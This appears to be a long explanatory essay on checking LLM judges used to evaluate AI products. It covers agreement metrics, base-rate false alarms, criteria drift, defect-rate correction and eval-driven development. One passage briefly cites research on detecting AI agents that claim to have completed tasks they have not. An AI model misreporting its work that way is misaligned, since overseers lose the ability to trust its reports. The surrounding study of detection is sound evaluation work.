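A judge can easily miss many defects and still get a good overall score. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 outputs are defective, and the judge catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 45 good outputs. It classifies 90% of the outputs correctly but misses 55 of the 100 defects.

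| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 45 | 55 |
| Good | 45 | 855 |

The judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 outputs, an accuracy of 90%, but a judge that passed everything would score the same. Its recall is 45%, its precision is 50%, and its kappa is about 0.42. It correctly passes 95% of the good outputs, as GPT-3.5 did. If the team blocks everything the judge flags, 55 of the remaining 910 outputs are still defective, so the defect rate falls only from 10% to 6%.

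More elaborate checking can do better. *LM vs LM* (2023), also in Yan's survey, had one model cross-examine another about its factual claims over several turns, looking for contradictions. With GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and a vote over three examinations, the method found 75% to 84% of the false claims, with 82% to 87% precision. It takes many model calls per claim, so it is better suited to offline testing than to use as a live guardrail.

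### Whether to trust correlations

The real weakness of rank correlations is that a judge can rank outputs perfectly while scoring them all too high or too low. The problem is not chance agreement, as the first section explained.

As one baseline, Thakur and colleagues used a program that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. It agreed poorly with people on individual answers, with a pi of 0.64. But when the researchers used its marks to rank the nine models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human one, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. The program marked the models too low but put them in nearly the right order, so it would be fine for choosing a model but poor for deciding which answers to show to users.

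Yan also uses a study of search results to argue that kappa is the more conservative measure. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared its grades with those of trained human assessors on five years of data from a search-engine competition. Yan reports kappas of 0.3 to 0.5 and rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, and attributes the gap to kappa being more conservative, but the two sets of numbers measure different things.

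| Year | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, relevant or not | Kendall's tau, ranking of systems | Spearman's rho, ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The kappas compare grades for individual passages. For the correlations, the researchers scored each of the 35 to 62 competing search systems by the quality of its top ten results, once using the human grades and once using GPT-4o's. They then compared the two rankings. Each system's score is an average over at least 43 queries, which cancels out many of the errors on single passages. GPT-4o matched the human grade on roughly 75% of the irrelevant passages and only 30% of the highly relevant ones, yet its grades ranked the systems almost exactly as the human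 grades did.

Dietz and colleagues warn that a good ranking doesn't prove the labels are good. They cite a study of conversational systems in which rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

Dietz and colleagues also found that a judge's ranking of systems can stop being reliable once the systems start using that judge. They used UMBRELA's judge to reorder the results of systems entered in a 2024 search competition, which improved the results according to human assessors. But when the same judge evaluated the reordered systems, it disagreed with people about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before. If there are no ties, that is a Kendall's tau of 0.64. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 according to the judge but 0.68 to 0.72 according to people. A product team would face the same problem if it used a judge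 to pick the best of several responses and then reported that judge's scores as evidence of quality.

Yan distrusts correlations but not kappa, although kappa doesn't reveal recall either. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a second judge that caught 90 of the 100 defects and wrongly flagged 168 good outputs would also have a kappa of 0.42, though its accuracy would be lower, at 82%. A bank checking for illegal financial advice might much prefer the second judge, while a team that can't review 258 flags might prefer the first. Only recall and precision show this trade-off, so Yan is right to prefer them, even though his argument against correlations is partly wrong.

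### Human performance as the standard

In November 2025, Yan argued that "the benchmark is human performance, not perfection". When someone asks for a judge with over 90% accuracy, he replies that human annotators rarely achieve that. He often sees kappas between annotators as low as 0.2 to 0.3, and says that tired annotators can miss half the defects. He would therefore consider a judge successful if it had higher recall and consistency than the annotators.

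Yan bases these figures on his own experience and cites no study. Published results show that agreement among human raters depends heavily on the task. The ceiling of 0.27 on the safety conversations fits Yan's range, but people marking trivia answers reached 0.96. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 would be excellent by the safety standard and poor by the trivia standard, so a team has to measure how well its own annotators agree before it can use the rule.

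There is some evidence that judges can find defects better than people can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which Yan's survey also covers, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code caught 80% to 85% of the bugs that contractors had planted, far more than human reviewers did. It also raised more trivial or imaginary problems than people did.

Human labels can be wrong in ordinary datasets too. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at passages that people had given the top relevance grade and GPT-4o had given 0. One query was about the daily life of Thai people, but the passage described the colours of the Thai flag, and the researchers agreed with GPT-4o.

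This is a problem for Yan's standard, because teams normally measure a judge against human labels. Suppose an annotator finds only 50 of the 100 defects in 1,000 outputs but never flags a good output. A perfect judge would flag all 100 defects, but half of those flags would count as false alarms against the annotator's labels, giving the judge a precision of 50% and a kappa of 0.64. To find out whether a judge is better than its annotators, a team needs more reliable labels than one tired person can provide. It could combine several people's votes, as Thakur and colleagues did, or have someone re-examine the outputs on which the judge and the annotator disagree.

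## Why Yan says a judge needs labelling and error analysis around it

Checking a judge against careful labels is one step in a larger routine, which Yan described in April 2025 in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*. Yan was writing against the hope that another tool, metric or judge will fix a weak product, and recommended applying the scientific method to the product's outputs instead. For an online shop's support assistant, the routine might go like this:

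1. The team reads a sample of conversations and notices that the assistant often misstates the returns policy.
2. It labels conversations pass or fail, ideally in equal numbers, making sure they cover the range of questions customers ask.
3. It looks for a cause. Perhaps the search component retrieves an old version of the policy, or the prompt contains conflicting instructions.
4. It changes the search component, keeps the old version as a control, and decides in advance what result would count against its explanation.
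5. It measures whether the misstatements have become rarer.
6. If they have, it keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the errors and tries another explanation.

A judge helps with step 5, and with monitoring the live product afterwards, because it can grade far more outputs than people can. Yan therefore says that judges amplify the labelling and feedback a team already has, but "can't compensate for neglect". If the shop's judge only checks whether replies are polite, its pass rate will stay high even while the assistant promises refunds the shop doesn't give. Someone has to read the conversations to discover that the team needs another check. Yan wants teams to keep sampling and labelling after the judge is running, and to study what users do as well as what they report.

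The essay isn't backed by data. In November 2025, Yan added an anecdote about a team that spent about four weeks on criteria, labels, judges and a system for running them, while stakeholders worried that this was a distraction. After two more weeks and dozens of experiments, the team had a working product, and it ran a few hundred more experiments in the following months. Automated grading clearly made experiments easier to run, but there was no comparison team that spent those four weeks differently. Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies build AI products, makes a similar claim in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*. He says the teams that succeed focus on measurement and barely talk about tools, but he too is drawing on experience, without a controlled comparison.

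Some successful products began without any of this. Anthropic's engineers write in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that teams can get "surprisingly far" on manual testing, intuition and using the product themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started with feedback from employees and users, and its developers added formal tests ("evals") later. The engineers say this approach stops working once a product has many users, because the team can't tell whether a complaint reflects a real decline or chance.

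### Criteria drift

The main research support for reading outputs before writing criteria is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). It introduces EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as prompts for a judge. The user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

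Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their default task was to check how GPT-3.5 had extracted well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs with mostly proper nouns. Another saw "#Nike" in some outputs and "Nike" in others, and had to rethink what the rule against hashtags meant.

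Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that "it is impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". That is a strong claim for a study of nine people in short sessions. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, so a new model could shift them again. This is plausible, though the study didn't test it.

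Drift can also mean lowering the standard to suit the model, as the proper-noun example suggests. Yan sees some value in this. *AlignEval* (October 2024) warns against criteria that current models can't meet and criteria for defects that rarely occur. But if a product that summarises medical records often left out allergies, that would be a reason to fix the product and keep the criterion.

Shankar and colleagues also measured EvalGen against SPADE, a system that chooses its criteria without human help, on two sets of GPT-3.5 outputs that two of the researchers had graded by hand.

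| Task | Bad outputs | Caught by SPADE | Caught by EvalGen | Good outputs wrongly failed (both systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing product descriptions | 49 of 100 | 49% | 73% | 39% |
| Extracting facts from medical calls | 27 of 84 | 33% | 33% | 10% |

Human involvement appears to have raised recall from 0.49 to 0.73 on the product task without adding false alarms, but it made no difference on the medical task. The two systems also selected their checks in different ways, so the choice of criteria may not explain the whole gain. Three of EvalGen's four product checks were ordinary code, which makes the comparison a weak test of LLM judges. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of drift, because the researchers settled EvalGen's criteria before running it.

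### Yan's procedure

*AlignEval* describes an app that Yan built to make people read their data first. A user uploads inputs and outputs, and can't write a criterion until they have labelled 20 pairs. Yan thinks even 20 is too few and suggests 50 to 100. Once the user has written a criterion, the app runs a judge and reports its recall, precision and kappa against the labels.

Once there are 50 labels, the app can also try to improve the judge's prompt. It uses half of the labels to compare versions and the other half for a final test. In Yan's example, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.571 to 0.722 on the first half and was 0.727 on the second. With 25 labels in each half, a few verdicts can change these scores a lot, and Yan warns that the two halves sometimes give very different results.

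The November 2025 version of the procedure requires more labels, at least 200, of which 50 to 100 should be failures. A good product may not fail that often, so Yan generates extra failures by running a smaller, weaker model on the same inputs. These mistakes are more natural than planted ones, but they may still be easier to spot than a strong model's.

Yan also suggests running a reasonably precise judge on unlabelled outputs and having people label the likely failures it flags. This saves time but mostly finds the kinds of failure the judge already recognises. Husain and Shreya Shankar, the lead researcher on EvalGen, therefore recommend in their FAQ *AI Evals* that every batch include some random conversations.

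The team uses 75% of the labels to write the judge's prompt and keeps 25% to test it. It builds one judge per criterion, combines the judges in a single program, and runs it after every product change. In Yan's example, replacing Claude Haiku 3.5 with Haiku 4.5 takes a one-line edit, and the evaluation results are ready after lunch.

The test set is the weak point. If the team has 50 failures, only about 12 end up in it. A judge that catches 10 of those 12 has a measured recall of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 98%, so the team can't tell whether the judge misses half the defects or almost none.

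Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure. They put 40% to 45% of these in the test set, which should include 30 to 50 failures if possible. If a judge caught 42 of 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would still be wide, at about 71% to 93%. Because labelling on this scale takes a lot of work, they advise fixing the product's prompt first, using code where a simple rule is enough, and building judges only for failures that persist.

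### False alarms when defects are rare

A test set with many failures helps measure recall, but it makes precision look much better than it will be in production. Suppose a judge flags 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. The table shows its results on 10,000 outputs.

| Defective outputs | Defects flagged | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94% |
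| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. A team that tested it on a balanced set would expect about one false alarm in every 17 flags, but if 1% of the team's live outputs were defective, six out of seven flags would be false alarms.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its judges flag outputs for analysts to review later. A second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading and failed to confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that only the measurement had changed.

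The company made three changes to its 21 judges:

- Most judges now grade an output up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps costs down.
- The team chose a model for each judge, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4.
- It rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive problems count as failures. The judge of flattery, for example, had failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, including warm but specific feedback on a student's paragraph. Under the new rubric, the number of phrases isn't enough by itself.

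On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were genuine. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were genuine, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. False alarms fell from 7.6% to 0.09% of all verdicts. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a safety check, while some of the old ones missed up to a quarter of theirs.

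The team tuned the judges on the same benchmark it used to report these results, so precision may be lower on new cases. It also used partly automatic rules to check the old flags but checked all the new ones by hand. Since it changed several things at once, nobody knows how much each change contributed.

The larger uncertainty is about recall on milder defects, which Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure. If runs were independent, a judge that caught 80% of the cases of some defect in one run would catch only 51% when three runs had to agree. Real runs tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the loss would be smaller, but a test of unmistakable failures wouldn't reveal it. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because analysts' time is scarce, and say the unanimous rule would be wrong for moderating live conversations.

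The same problem occurs outside education. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), researchers tried to detect AI agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. When a small classifier flagged 10% of the runs, half of its flags were false alarms. The researchers concluded that neither the classifier nor an LLM judge was precise enough to use without human review.

### Correcting the defect rate

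Yan also uses judges to decide whether a product is ready for release. In the November 2025 example, the defect rate has to be below 5%, and a test on 200 outputs finds 3%. The 95% confidence interval is ± 2.4 points, so the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. With 400 outputs and the same 3% rate, the interval narrows to ± 1.7 points, and the product passes because the upper end is 4.7%.

That calculation only covers the luck of which outputs the team happened to sample, and assumes that every verdict is right. An imperfect judge flags some of the defects and some of the good outputs:

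observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the judge has 60% recall and no false alarms, an observed defect rate of 3% means a true rate of 5%, and the product doesn't meet the requirement. False alarms raise the observed rate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good outputs will report about 5% defects in a perfect product, so it can't show that a product meets Yan's requirement unless the team corrects its score.

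This correction dates from a 1978 paper on imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), using an equivalent formula written in terms of accuracy. Their confidence interval also allows for uncertainty in the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, which the team has estimated from a limited number of human labels.

This makes a big difference with a test set of the size Yan suggests. Suppose the set contains 12 defects and 38 good outputs, and the judge catches 7 of the defects and raises no false alarms. It then flags 3% of 400 new outputs. Yan's method gives an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%, while Lee and colleagues' gives roughly 0% to 11%. Most of the extra width comes from the good outputs, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of several per cent could easily raise no false alarms on 38 of them. A team measuring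 a low defect rate therefore needs many labelled good outputs, even though Yan's advice is mostly about collecting failures.

The correction still works if defects are rarer in production than in the labelled set, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Changing the model could alter both. If a judge catches 80% of an old model's crude errors but only 50% of a new model's subtler ones, two products with a true defect rate of 10% will appear to have rates of 8% and 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of labels to correct the scores of several models unless the team can justify it. Yan's procedure makes it easy to rerun the judges after switching models, but a team also has to label some of the new model's outputs before it can trust the comparison.

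### Whether to write the tests first

The April 2025 essay also recommends eval-driven development, in which a team defines success and writes the tests before it builds an AI feature. Yan compares this to test-driven programming and to the long-standing practice of building machine-learning models against a validation set. Defining success first is hard to reconcile with criteria drift, and with Yan's own advice in *AlignEval* to resist defining criteria before looking at the data.

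Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" when asked whether teams should practise eval-driven development. They argue that ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways but a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that writes its tests first will spend effort on failures it has only imagined. They make an exception for rules that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

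Yan could reply that the first thing a team tests in eval-driven development is a baseline, which may be just a simple prompt. The shop could write a one-paragraph prompt for its assistant, run it on 100 real customer questions, and read and label the answers before writing its criteria and building the rest. The criteria would then come from real outputs, and the tests would still come before most of the engineering. But Yan's essay puts the success criteria before the baseline, so this reply requires swapping the first two steps.

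Anthropic's engineers give another reason for starting early. Two people can read the same specification and disagree about how the product should handle an unusual case, and writing a test forces them to settle the question, even if they revise the answer later. Yet the engineers advise beginning with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which requires something that has already failed. The workshop in Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) likewise starts with an unreliable agent, for which participants write ten test cases. In practice, this is close to what Husain and Shankar recommend.

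### Automating the process

By 2026, Anthropic had released a plugin for Claude Code that helps developers build evals, check the graders and use the evals to improve a product. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying it in September with a colleague, Isaac Flath, on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

Claude listed possible failures and asked them to choose one before they had read any conversations. They accepted its recommendation, the rules for transferring a call, without knowing whether transfers were a real problem. Claude then asked them to skim long conversations in a text file and report wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it asked whether they would have scored any case differently, but it showed them only the label totals, so they couldn't tell. The finished evaluator was a small version of the "God Evaluator" that Yan warns against.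 It combined four checks into one verdict, although three needed only code and the fourth needed an LLM judge.

The plugin was better at finding problems. It found issues with formatting, voice calls and handing customers to staff, and Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that searches for failures in a single pass. He still decided not to use it for now. Husain isn't a neutral reviewer, because he teaches a course on evals and prefers a set of tools that he and Shankar made. He also tried the plugin on only one product. Its developer has promised to update it in response to his comments.

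The trial suggests that an agent can do much of the searching for failures, but that people still need to decide which ones matter. Husain and Shankar divide the work similarly. A person who knows the product reads at least 30 conversations and takes notes before seeing any of the agent's suggestions, which can bias their judgment if they come too early. The agent then looks for similar failures in the remaining conversations, and the person accepts or rejects each one.
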